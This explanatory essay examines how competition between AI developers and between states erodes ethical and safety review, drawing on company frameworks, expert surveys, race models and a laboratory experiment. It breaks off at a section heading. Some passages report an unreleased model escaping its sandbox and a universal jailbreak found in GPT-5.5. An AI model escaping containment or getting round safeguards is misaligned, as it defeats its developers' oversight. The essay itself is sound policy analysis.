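# How competition between technology companies and between states pushes aside ethical review of AI

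## What ethical review is and who is racing

Ethical review of artificial intelligence (AI) is an assessment of whether an organisation should build or release an AI system, and on what terms, made before the organisation decides. Large technology companies have principles, committees and specialist staff for this purpose, and California and the European Union now require parts of it by law. Companies are racing to sell the most capable systems, and states are racing to have them. Critics argue that this competition weakens ethical review because both give up careful checking to keep pace. Researchers use the term "race dynamics" for situations in which each party moves faster or takes more risk because it expects its rivals to do so.

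Two kinds of teams do most of the reviewing. An ethics team examines harms to users and the public, such as bias, deception or abuse. A safety team examines a model's dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, and the risk that the model will act against its developers' intentions.

### One model from training to launch

Suppose a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, trains a new model called Heron. The company works roughly as OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, describes its own practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment (use by customers).

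Training comes first and takes weeks or months. Computers adjust Heron's internal numbers until it predicts text well, then reward it for completing tasks, which is called reinforcement learning. Someone can refuse to start the run or halt it midway. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI treats that as something to build towards. There is a precedent for refusal at this stage. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed computing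 environment where developers test a model.

Next, Heron goes to the company's staff, who use it to write code and run experiments. This is the company's second chance to refuse approval. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows a model to be approved for further development and internal use if the "residual risk", the danger left after safeguards are in place, stays within acceptable levels. No customer is waiting yet, so a refusal would have little public consequence, though the engineers would lose a tool that could have helped them build the next model.

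Before customers get Heron, the safety team runs safety evaluations, which measure what a model can do or tends to do and give reviewers evidence. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a new tier of danger. In cyber offence, a model reaches the second of three tiers if it removes the bottlenecks that keep small organisations from attacking at scale. It reaches the third if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human help. Scores alone do not settle which tier a model has reached, so reviewers also use red-teaming (specialists attacking the model on purpose), outside experts and slower third-party tests.

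OpenAI treats a one-time test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because better ways of drawing them out may appear later. The less time testers have, the further their bound may fall below the model's true abilities. Testers say "no" by finding either that Heron has crossed a threshold or that nobody can rule it out.

OpenAI's document is an example of a safety framework, a company's published policy stating which model abilities trigger which precautions. It covers four dangers: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. It addresses severe harms, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Bias in a hiring tool would almost certainly fall below that threshold, so an ethics team worried about it needs another way to influence the decision, and companies publish little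 about how a team could do so. George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* reports that responsible-AI terms make up 0.004% of all words in technical documentation from Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A word count is a crude measure, but the researchers also checked the websites of those three companies and of Elon Musk's xAI, and found no statement of who is accountable for harm from the company's chatbots on any of them.

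The release decision comes next. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two documents that inform it: a Capabilities Report on whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report on whether the protections work. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reads both and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, top leadership can approve or reject that recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The advisory group can therefore only advise. Stop authority, the formal power to delay or block a release, belongs to people above it who also answer for revenue. OpenAI promises to hold back a model whose remaining risk is too high, but it determines whether a model has crossed a threshold through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

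A review can approve a release with conditions. In 2026, ahead of its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that only a group of testers would at first get the most advanced cybersecurity functions. At launch, the developer also publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and known risks. OpenAI introduces its *GPT-5.6 system card* as "a detailed report of the work we did" on safety before deployment. Outsiders usually see such a card when the model is already going out to customers, so critics can hold the developer to what it says, but it comes too late to stop Heron's release.

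After launch, the only way left to reject an AI system is to withdraw it. Meta, the owner of Facebook, took down a demo of its scientific model Galactica in November 2022 after three days of criticism from scholars that it generated unreliable information, according to the early 2023 Axios article *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty*.

### The companies and the states

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index that covers the main developers. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies. These included the American developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Mistral of France, according to *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic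 came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The three that failed were xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, one each from the United States, China and Europe. Several of the reviewers are prominent advocates who share the institute's worries, and Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models.

Some of these rivals have financial ties. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, even though Google competes with it. The big cloud companies also sell access to developers' models. *GPT-6 Astra Crosses a New Capability Threshold* (2026) lists Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock among the places where businesses would get OpenAI's model. Investors and resellers of this size have their own reasons to want a launch on time, as do large customers. Those customers now include armed forces, although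 several developers once broadly prohibited military work.

States compete in this race, buy AI and regulate it. The United States and China are the chief rivals. Each has its own developers, buys AI for its military and intelligence services, and regulates the companies it wants to succeed. The United Kingdom hosts Google DeepMind's headquarters and runs the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The European Union has Mistral but has more influence as a regulator. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to satisfy the code of practice under the EU's AI Act and partly to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

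### The claim in three steps

The argument that competition pushes review aside runs as follows.

1. Rivalry raises the cost of delay.
2. Review causes delay.
3. So review loses time, power or staff.

Axios described an early example of the first step. OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 with guardrails against abuse. Stable Diffusion, a smaller rival, then drew attention away from it by offering a similar service with far fewer limits. Google had also held back its strongest systems, but after ChatGPT appeared it reportedly declared a "code red" to ship AI projects more aggressively. Economists and game theorists have formally modeled the same pressure.

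Only some ethical review slows development. Testers can run many evaluations during training without adding days to the schedule. Reading the results does add time, and the delay is longest when testers find problems that have to be fixed and retested.

The third step does not follow logically from the other two. A company can accept the delay, hire more reviewers so that they finish sooner, or try to persuade its rivals to wait too. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 shows that a leading competitor can stop, at least for a while and after a serious incident. The next month its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed with staff a voluntary pause in coordination with rival companies, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The wish to coordinate fits the first step rather well, since a company loses less by pausing if its rivals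 pause too.

Ethics washing means displaying ethical principles or ethics bodies for the sake of reputation without letting them change decisions. Ethics suppression, a term from Frimpong's *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), means that an ethical review still formally exists but has lost its real influence.

### How widely experts hold it

Worry about whether AI will serve the public good predates ChatGPT. In the summer of 2020, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technology developers, business and policy leaders, researchers and activists whether most AI systems in use by 2030 would employ ethical principles focused primarily on the public good. Of the 602 respondents, 68% said no and 32% said yes (Rainie, Anderson and Vogels, 2021, *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm*).

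Rainie and colleagues summarised one theme in the written answers as the view that global competition, especially between China and the United States, would matter more to the development of AI than any ethical issue, so that "ethics takes a back seat". Other pessimists said that nobody agrees on what "ethical" means, or that profit and social control drive the field whoever is ahead, so the 68% doesn't measure how many blamed competition. Some optimists expected market forces, together with the law, to drive out the worst systems. Pew called the exercise a nonscientific canvassing, and its numbers describe only the people who replied.

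A more careful attempt, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026), reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasoning and may revise their answers. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which were held between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, and the experts rated the severity of only those they knew about. For each of these, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

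One of the 24 was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. This is close to the claim above. Its average severity was 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts put the chance of it causing catastrophic harm within five years at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6) if organisations and governments carry on as usual. With pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures, the estimate fell to 7%, one of the largest drops in the study. The experts may think racing is fairly easy to restrain, or the estimate may have fallen so far because it started high. Saeri and colleagues could not tell which.

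They think a developer who slows down for safety bears the competitive disadvantage alone, while society at large gets the benefit. One anonymous panellist expected firms to release models even when they knew internally that great harm was probable, as carmakers and chemical companies had done before. Another thought industry could make the race less intense with very easy steps, such as a mutual insurer through which developers would police each other, but was less sure about rivalry between states.

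These numbers should be treated with some caution. Only 68 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in competitive dynamics, and people who specialise in a danger may well rate it high. When all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. The panel came mostly from Europe and North America (79%), and its members are not proven forecasters. Earlier research found that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than good forecasters do. Most importantly, the study measured how much harm experts expect from racing, not whether companies have shortened tests or weakened their reviewers.

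The claim is standard in AI safety research. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of a safety textbook, lists race dynamics as a pressure to deploy systems before adequate testing. But a standard claim can still rest on thin evidence, and the evidence for this one has to come from decisions at particular companies.

### What kind of record each case rests on

Most of those decisions happen in private, so the strength of a case depends on how the information got out.

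Sworn testimony has the strongest safeguards against false statements, because a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, and in court the other side can cross-examine. It is good evidence of what the witness saw, said and did, and weaker evidence of why somebody else acted. Many witnesses in company disputes also have a stake in the outcome, such as shares or a grievance.

Company documents (frameworks, system cards, internal memos) show what a company promised or reported on a given date, and comparing two versions shows whether a promise changed. They are weak evidence of what the company does. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the company "may solicit" input from outside experts but does not have to. Passages that embarrass the company are more credible than those that flatter it. Outside scorecards have the same weakness. As Axios noted, the AI Safety Index relies largely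 on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, and four of the nine companies did not answer its survey.

A leaked recording preserves a speaker's exact words better than anyone's memory can, but the listener still needs to know that it is genuine and what was said before and after the extract. Executives who address their staff are often trying to persuade or calm them, so a recording is better evidence of what they said than of what they believed.

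Press reports from unnamed staff vary the most in reliability. Only the reporter knows who is speaking and can judge how close they were to events. Such a report is more credible when several people confirm it independently, when the reporter has seen documents, or when the company concedes the facts and disputes only their meaning. It is less credible when retold. Siddiqui's account of Altman's remarks, for instance, draws on a Bloomberg report of an internal meeting, so it is at least two steps removed from the meeting itself. Unhappy employees are also more likely to talk than contented ones, so these reports are better evidence that something happened once than of how common it is.

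Allegations in a lawsuit are the weakest evidence by themselves, because lawyers write a complaint to win and no court has tested it at the time of filing. But the defendant has to answer the complaint's specific assertions, and litigation can make internal messages public. An internal message that gave a rival's launch date as the reason for a deadline would be better evidence for the three-step claim than any survey, because it would record the motive at the time.

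## Why rivals make caution costly: models and an experiment

An internal message about a rival's launch date would show that competition influenced one decision. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a more general argument. Even if a company's leaders would rather be careful, they may find that they lose the race by doing so. Researchers have built models of such races for more than a decade. Several are simple enough that readers can check them by hand and easily see their assumptions.

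### A race between two teams

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which it cannot change during the race, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c minus s wins, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions.

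The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 minus s. A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe win at 1 minus e, where e stands for enmity. When e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. How much safety can the leader afford?

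1. The leader chooses a safety level s. To overtake, the laggard has to make up the gap, so it must go below s − D.
2. If the laggard overtakes by the smallest possible margin, its own AI works with probability of about s − D. A safe win is worth 1, so overtaking is worth s − D.
3. If the laggard holds back, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the laggard values that outcome at 1 − e. Holding back is worth s(1 − e).
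4. The laggard holds back as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − D. That simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader therefore sets its safety level at D/e, or at 1 if D/e is greater than 1. At any level above D/e, the laggard would gain by undercutting the leader. The leader has no reason to go lower, because extra safety makes its win worth more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula but explain it in one sentence, without these steps.

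With a lead of D = 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to e = 0.4, it can maintain a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. At that lower enmity, a lead of 0.4 or more would allow complete safety. If the two teams are level (D = 0), safety is 0 at any enmity above zero.

Both teams can end up worse off as a result. At D = 0.2 and e = 0.4, the leader expects a payoff of 0.5 and the laggard 0.3. If the leader could win with complete safety, these payoffs would double to 1 and 0.6. But if the leader chose complete safety, the laggard could overtake with a safety level just under 0.8, which would raise its expected payoff from 0.6 to almost 0.8. Each team understands and weighs the danger, but cuts precautions because the other would gain if it didn't.

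### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also examine how the danger changes with the number of teams and with what the teams know. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The smaller μ is, the less the teams tend to differ in capability, and the more often skimping on precautions decides the race.

Their formulas give the chance of disaster in three conditions: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows them all. Three worked cases:

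| Teams | Enmity (e) | Spread of skill (μ) | No team knows | Each knows its own | All know all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in all three cases, and Armstrong and colleagues find that this holds generally. A team that discovers a rival close behind cuts its precautions sharply, while a team that doesn't know the gap has to settle on one level of precaution for every possible gap. But in the bottom row, where enmity and the spread of skill are both low, full knowledge is safer than private knowledge, so the popular summary of the paper, that more information means more danger, is too simple.

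The effect of adding teams also depends on what the teams know. More teams always increase the danger when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, or when every team knows every team's capability. When teams know only their own capability, adding more can reduce the danger. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is then 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

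The paper does not estimate e, D or μ for any real team, so it can support the claim that closer rivals and greater enmity reduce caution, but not a claim about how much. It also assumes a single choice and a single prize. Later work mostly relaxes one of these assumptions.

### When rules help, and when trust is enough

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race over many rounds. Safe developers give up some of their payoff each round and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers keep that payoff and move faster, at 1.5 in the main example, but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. The model uses evolutionary game theory, so players copy whoever is doing better instead of calculating the best strategy.

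In a short race, where the final prize is worth far more than anything earned along the way, the prize arrives 1.5 times as fast if every developer cuts corners, but each risks losing its gains. Developers as a group are therefore better off safe once the probability of that loss exceeds 1 − 1/1.5, or 0.33. But safe behaviour spreads by imitation only once the probability exceeds 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 0.78, because an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize.

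When the risk is between 0.33 and 0.78, the developers would all do better by acting safely but gradually come to act unsafely anyway, so regulation helps. Above 0.78, the danger is enough to deter them. Below 0.33, Han and colleagues conclude that safety rules would do harm by slowing progress.

That last conclusion needs a large caveat, because "social welfare" in this model is the average payoff of the developers and excludes job applicants, patients and bystanders. In the main version, only the careless developer suffers the setback, while in an extension the other developers share it. A regulator of medicines or aircraft also wouldn't call a one-in-three chance of ruin low risk.

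The thresholds depend heavily on the winner taking everything. Even as the speed gained by cutting corners approaches zero, the upper threshold falls only to 0.67, because a tiny lead still wins the whole prize. With more than two teams, the upper threshold rises and the zone in which danger alone deters developers from cutting corners disappears, because a single team that cuts corners can beat the rest.

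In a long race, income along the way matters more than the distant prize, and safe strategies tend to dominate, including one that starts safe and then copies the rival's last move. Where a developer's interests still differ from the group's, Han and colleagues find developers too cautious and recommend that policymakers encourage risk, the reverse of their advice for a short race. A regulator would therefore need to know which kind of race AI developers are in. Developers who sell one model after another seem closer to the long race, but executives who expect a sudden leap to far more powerful AI may act as though they are in the short one.

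In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out that AI may have no finish line, only a continuing effort to stay ahead. They ask when companies would develop AI responsibly on the understanding that others will too. All three gave OpenAI as their affiliation. OpenAI, one of the main competitors, publicly accepted their argument years before ChatGPT, repeating in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) their warning that competitive pressure could lead companies to under-invest in safety.

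They reduce the problem to four payoffs and one probability. A company that is careful gets a if its rival is careful too and b if it isn't. A company that cuts corners gets c if its rival is careful and d if both cut corners. If p is the company's estimate of the chance that its rival will be careful, care is rational when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

In an invented example, suppose that mutual care is worth 4 to a company (a), being careful alone 0 (b), cutting corners alone 3 (c) and mutual corner-cutting 2 (d). Care is then the better choice only if the company is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will also be careful. If fines or lawsuits reduce the value of cutting corners alone from 3 to 1, the threshold falls to 40%. If cutting corners alone is worth 5, more than mutual care, then cutting corners is the better choice in a single round however much the company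 trusts its rival.

Askell and colleagues derive from this inequality five factors that make cooperation more likely: more trust in the rival, a larger gain from mutual care, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a worse result when everyone cuts corners. They think repeated dealings also help, because a company can build trust early and punish a breach later. They note that their model leaves out some complications: care comes in degrees, companies may neglect it without deciding to, and outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept an agreement.

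How far rivalry pushes review aside therefore depends partly on whether anyone can change the payoffs. The two teams in Armstrong's model can only choose between speed and safety, whereas Askell's companies, or a government, can change the payoffs through liability, inspection and other methods used in proposals for coordination.

### States and desperate laggards

States, unlike companies, can treat a rival's success as a threat to their survival. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue informally that a contest between the United States and China could set off a race to the bottom in safety practice and regulation.

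*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a risky technology over time and must each decide whether to deploy it before learning how to make it safe. The state that is behind waits if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or if it is too weak to have much chance of winning. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it deploys the technology before it is safe. In that case, the shared risk falls once the laggard catches up.

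This contradicts the simplest result of Armstrong's model, in which a race between evenly matched teams is the most dangerous. The models differ because Armstrong's trailing team has a fixed capability and can gain ground only by dropping precautions, whereas a state that catches up in Stafford and colleagues' model has learned enough to compete more safely. Whether a close race between real developers is worse than a lopsided one therefore depends on whether the knowledge that makes a system powerful also makes it safer to handle.

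Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. If states are holding back a technology because it is too dangerous, making it somewhat safer may lead them to use it, and the extra use can cancel or outweigh the improvement. An ethical review that fixes only some of a system's problems could have the same effect by leading a hesitant company to launch it, but the model concerns states, so this parallel is tentative.

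Self-interest can also favour a pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can either observe a moratorium, which carries no risk of catastrophe, or race, in which case a win has an 85% chance of being safe. A country gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely, so W measures how much winning matters. If two equal countries both pause, each expects 1 − W/2. If catastrophe counts as 0, a country certain to win by racing expects 0.85. A mutual pause is better than even a guaranteed win whenever W is below 0.3. The argument for racing is therefore only as strong as the belief that coming second would be terrible, so governments have reason to examine that belief.

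### What the 2025 and 2026 models add

Recent economic work models firms more realistically. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety as it pursues artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of existential catastrophe rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances, which is an awkward result for competition authorities.

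*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result. Ordinary investment theory favors waiting when a mistake would be expensive and irreversible. But if a catastrophe would hurt every player equally, whoever triggered it, its size cancels out when a player compares moving first with moving second, so the players race as though the danger weren't there. In Armstrong's model, the laggard does hold back at some point, because overtaking would make disaster more likely. The two models differ on whether one player's restraint lowers the total risk. For a real company, that probably depends on how many others are close behind.

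In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing frontier AI development so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models whether two firms would do so voluntarily. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate below full speed. Slowing down is easier to sustain if safety knowledge grows faster, the hazard is higher, or the firms care more about the future. But more safety research alone would not rule out a race. Even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can, racing can remain stable, because neither firm gains by slowing down if it expects the other to race.

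*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model of the same design, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when capabilities are hidden. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, everyone is safer when capabilities are unknown. The teams in that model choose once and can't respond to one another, whereas firms trying to keep to a slower pace have to see whether the other is keeping to it too. Secrecy between laboratories may therefore improve safety when there is no prospect of restraint, but make restraint harder to sustain when it is possible.

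### Does safety always cost speed?

These models are based on the assumption that care slows a developer down. The argument of Askell and colleagues requires only the weaker assumption that safety work, even if it speeds up development somewhat, does so less than spending the same money elsewhere would, though even this is doubtful in some cases.

Carelessness can slow a company down. With better review beforehand, OpenAI might have avoided its 2026 pause and Meta might not have had to withdraw Galactica. Evaluations that run during training also add few days.

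Being early may also be worth less than it is in the models. A company that enters a market later can copy the front-runner's research, see what customers want, and wait for regulators to decide. Askell and colleagues cite business research which finds that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. They accept that this would make a race to the bottom less likely, and describe their paper as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios.

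Customers also tend to pay more for safe products and avoid companies with a bad reputation, and courts can make a company pay for harm. Drug companies gain a great deal from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on product safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and the market make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. On this view, competition ruins review only when the company responsible for a failure bears little of its cost.

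Three things reduce what a company loses when its AI fails. Buyers can seldom judge whether a complex model is safe. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought it. For example, a court buys a tool for predicting reoffending, but the accused suffer if it is biased. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so it has too little financial reason to prevent the worst outcomes. This analysis dates from 2019. California and the EU have since required safety documents from frontier developers, which presumably makes some failures more expensive.

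The same reasoning suggests that competition threatens ethics review more than safety review. In Armstrong's model, the winner suffers along with everyone else from a disaster it causes, so it has some reason to listen to a safety team. But a company whose hiring tool rejects good candidates without anyone noticing may suffer nothing for years. Ethics teams deal mostly with harm to people outside the company, so the models may understate the pressure on them. Each race model discussed here uses a single quantity called safety, without separating the two kinds of review.

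### What happened when people played the race

The models assume that players are perfectly rational or imitate others mechanically, and real people may behave differently. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reviews laboratory research on contests, which has found that participants take greater risks when risk improves their relative performance, when they are unlikely to win, and when more of the prize goes to the winner. The effects vary with a player's rank, gender and earlier results. Few of those experiments resembled a technology race, in which a risky move brings a player closer to the finish but also adds to a danger that builds up over time.

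Fernández Domingos and Han built such a race and recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They analysed the choices of 338, as most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. Han also led the 2019 work on regulation. The Future of Life Institute helped fund the experiment.

Each participant played a company and faced one anonymous competitor. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player 1 step forward and Unsafe moved them 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points right away. A player who chose it against a Safe rival earned 2.4 points, while the rival earned 0.6. If both chose Unsafe, each earned 2 points, and if both chose Safe, each earned 1. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an expected length of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points,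 worth £2.

The winner, but not the loser, then risked losing everything they had earned in the race. This risk was the group's maximum (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

If both players always chose the safe option, each could expect 59 points. If both always chose the unsafe option, each could expect about 61 points in the 10% risk group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group.

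The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not change them to fit the results. They expected players facing a 90% maximum to be more careful than players facing 60%. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play. The results supported neither hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%, and their choice of gamble did not predict unsafe play.

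The researchers added the 10% group later, after the first results had surprised them. Unsafe play was more common in this group, at 64.0%, and the difference from each of the other groups is statistically significant in a direct comparison. But participants in the added group played months later and had a different mix of nationalities (69% were South African, against 23% in the 60% group), and the difference is no longer significant in analyses that account for nationality and other characteristics. People may respond to very large changes in risk, but this experiment is only weak evidence that they do.

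Unsafe play was, however, associated with the rival's behaviour. The researchers devised this exploratory analysis after their registered hypotheses had failed, so the finding is a lead for further research more than a confirmed result. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a choice vary with several factors at once. Among players who had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe next were 84% higher if the rival had played Unsafe in the same round (coefficient 0.607, odds ratio 1.84). For example, a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move by the rival would have about a 65% chance after an Unsafe one.

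With a standard error of 0.192, the 95% confidence interval for that odds ratio is roughly 1.3 to 2.7. The estimate is smaller in the kind of analysis the researchers had registered, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. There the coefficient is 0.282, an odds ratio of 1.33, and just misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). Part of the apparent reaction may therefore come from pairs of similar players who would both have taken risks anyway.

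The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had played Safe, each additional step a player was behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of playing Unsafe. That estimate is barely significant when the analysis controls for each player's opening move (p = 0.048) and not significant when it doesn't (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played Unsafe, the pattern disappears or reverses slightly. Fear of falling behind would explain some of these choices, but the data do not establish that it caused them.

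To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two kinds of copycat who repeat the rival's last move, one opening with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Always playing safe is never stable in this game, because a copycat who opens with Unsafe gets half a step ahead of a safe player, stays there, and wins with almost no risk. At the 90% maximum, the copycat who opens with Safe does best, partly because, under this game's rules, a player who trails an unsafe rival by half a step cannot suffer a setback.

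*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has large language models play the companies in the same game, extends the race to more than two companies, and reports that the models follow more extreme policies than people do.

### From paired strangers to companies

The experiment can show that ordinary people, given these incentives, choose the risky option more than half the time, even when the winner could lose nearly everything. The theoretical case would be weaker if people in such a race had refused to play recklessly. The result also gives some support to the idea that people match a rival's conduct more readily than they adjust to a stated level of risk.

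The experiment cannot show that competition caused the recklessness, because every participant had a rival and the researchers varied only the risk. Testing this would require a group that faced the same choices alone, or one with a smaller prize for coming first. The regressions also don't establish that one player's move caused the next, since each move depends on everything both players have done before, as Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge.

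The participants' situation also differed considerably from an AI company's. They played for a couple of pounds, for a few minutes, against someone they would never meet. Only they could suffer from their choices, whereas a released model can harm millions of people who had no say. They had no customers, regulators or reputation to protect. Each participant also decided alone, while a company has engineers who want to ship and reviewers who may object. A game with one decision-maker per company cannot show what happens between those groups, which is what matters for ethical review.

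After each round, the players also saw whether their competitor had been safe or unsafe. Real developers seldom know how thoroughly a rival is testing its next model, and usually find out from a system card on launch day, if at all. Until then they must rely on launch dates, rumours and benchmark scores, which are much better evidence of a rival's speed than of its caution. A company could therefore cut its own testing because it wrongly believes that a rival is being reckless.

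## Testing time cut to meet launch dates

When a rival announces a launch date, a developer has a reason to launch sooner if customers will compare the two models. It tends to save the time by shortening review, because review is the last big job before launch.

In the Heron example, with invented numbers, the company plans to launch eight weeks after training ends. This allows four weeks for testing, two to fix what the testers find, one to retest and one to decide. Then a rival announces a competing model, and the company's leaders bring the launch forward by six weeks. Training is already over, so the reviewers have two weeks to do eight weeks of work. Review time also shrinks without a rival's announcement if leaders fix a launch date early and training overruns.

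### What testers lose

Testers need a finished or nearly finished model. They can start earlier on a checkpoint, a version saved partway through development, but further training may change what the model can do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model may change significantly even during a four-week test. A developer in a hurry can therefore test the finished model briefly or an earlier version for longer.

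Outside testers also need suitable access. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may fail a test of whether it can help build a weapon even if it has the knowledge, so testers ask for a "helpful-only" version without that training. The company has to set up this access and agree on confidentiality terms with the testers. OpenAI says it gave GPT-5's outside testers early checkpoints, some of its own results and versions with fewer safeguards.

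Testers have to draw out a model's hidden abilities, which researchers call elicitation. A model that fails a task at first may succeed with better instructions, the right tools, or extra training on relevant material (fine-tuning). According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators who have one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. However, longer tests take up the developer's staff and may delay the release.

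Finally, the developer has to fix what the testers found, and the testers have to check that the repair works. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak" in GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. A universal jailbreak is a method of getting past a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the repair. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not properly test the final configuration. Lack of time may not have been the reason, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's statement that the repair worked.

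A short deadline affects some kinds of testing more than others. Standard benchmarks can run overnight, so developers still run them. Custom tests, fine-tuning and retesting are easier to drop, but they probably offer the best chance of finding a danger nobody expected.

### GPT-4o, May 2024

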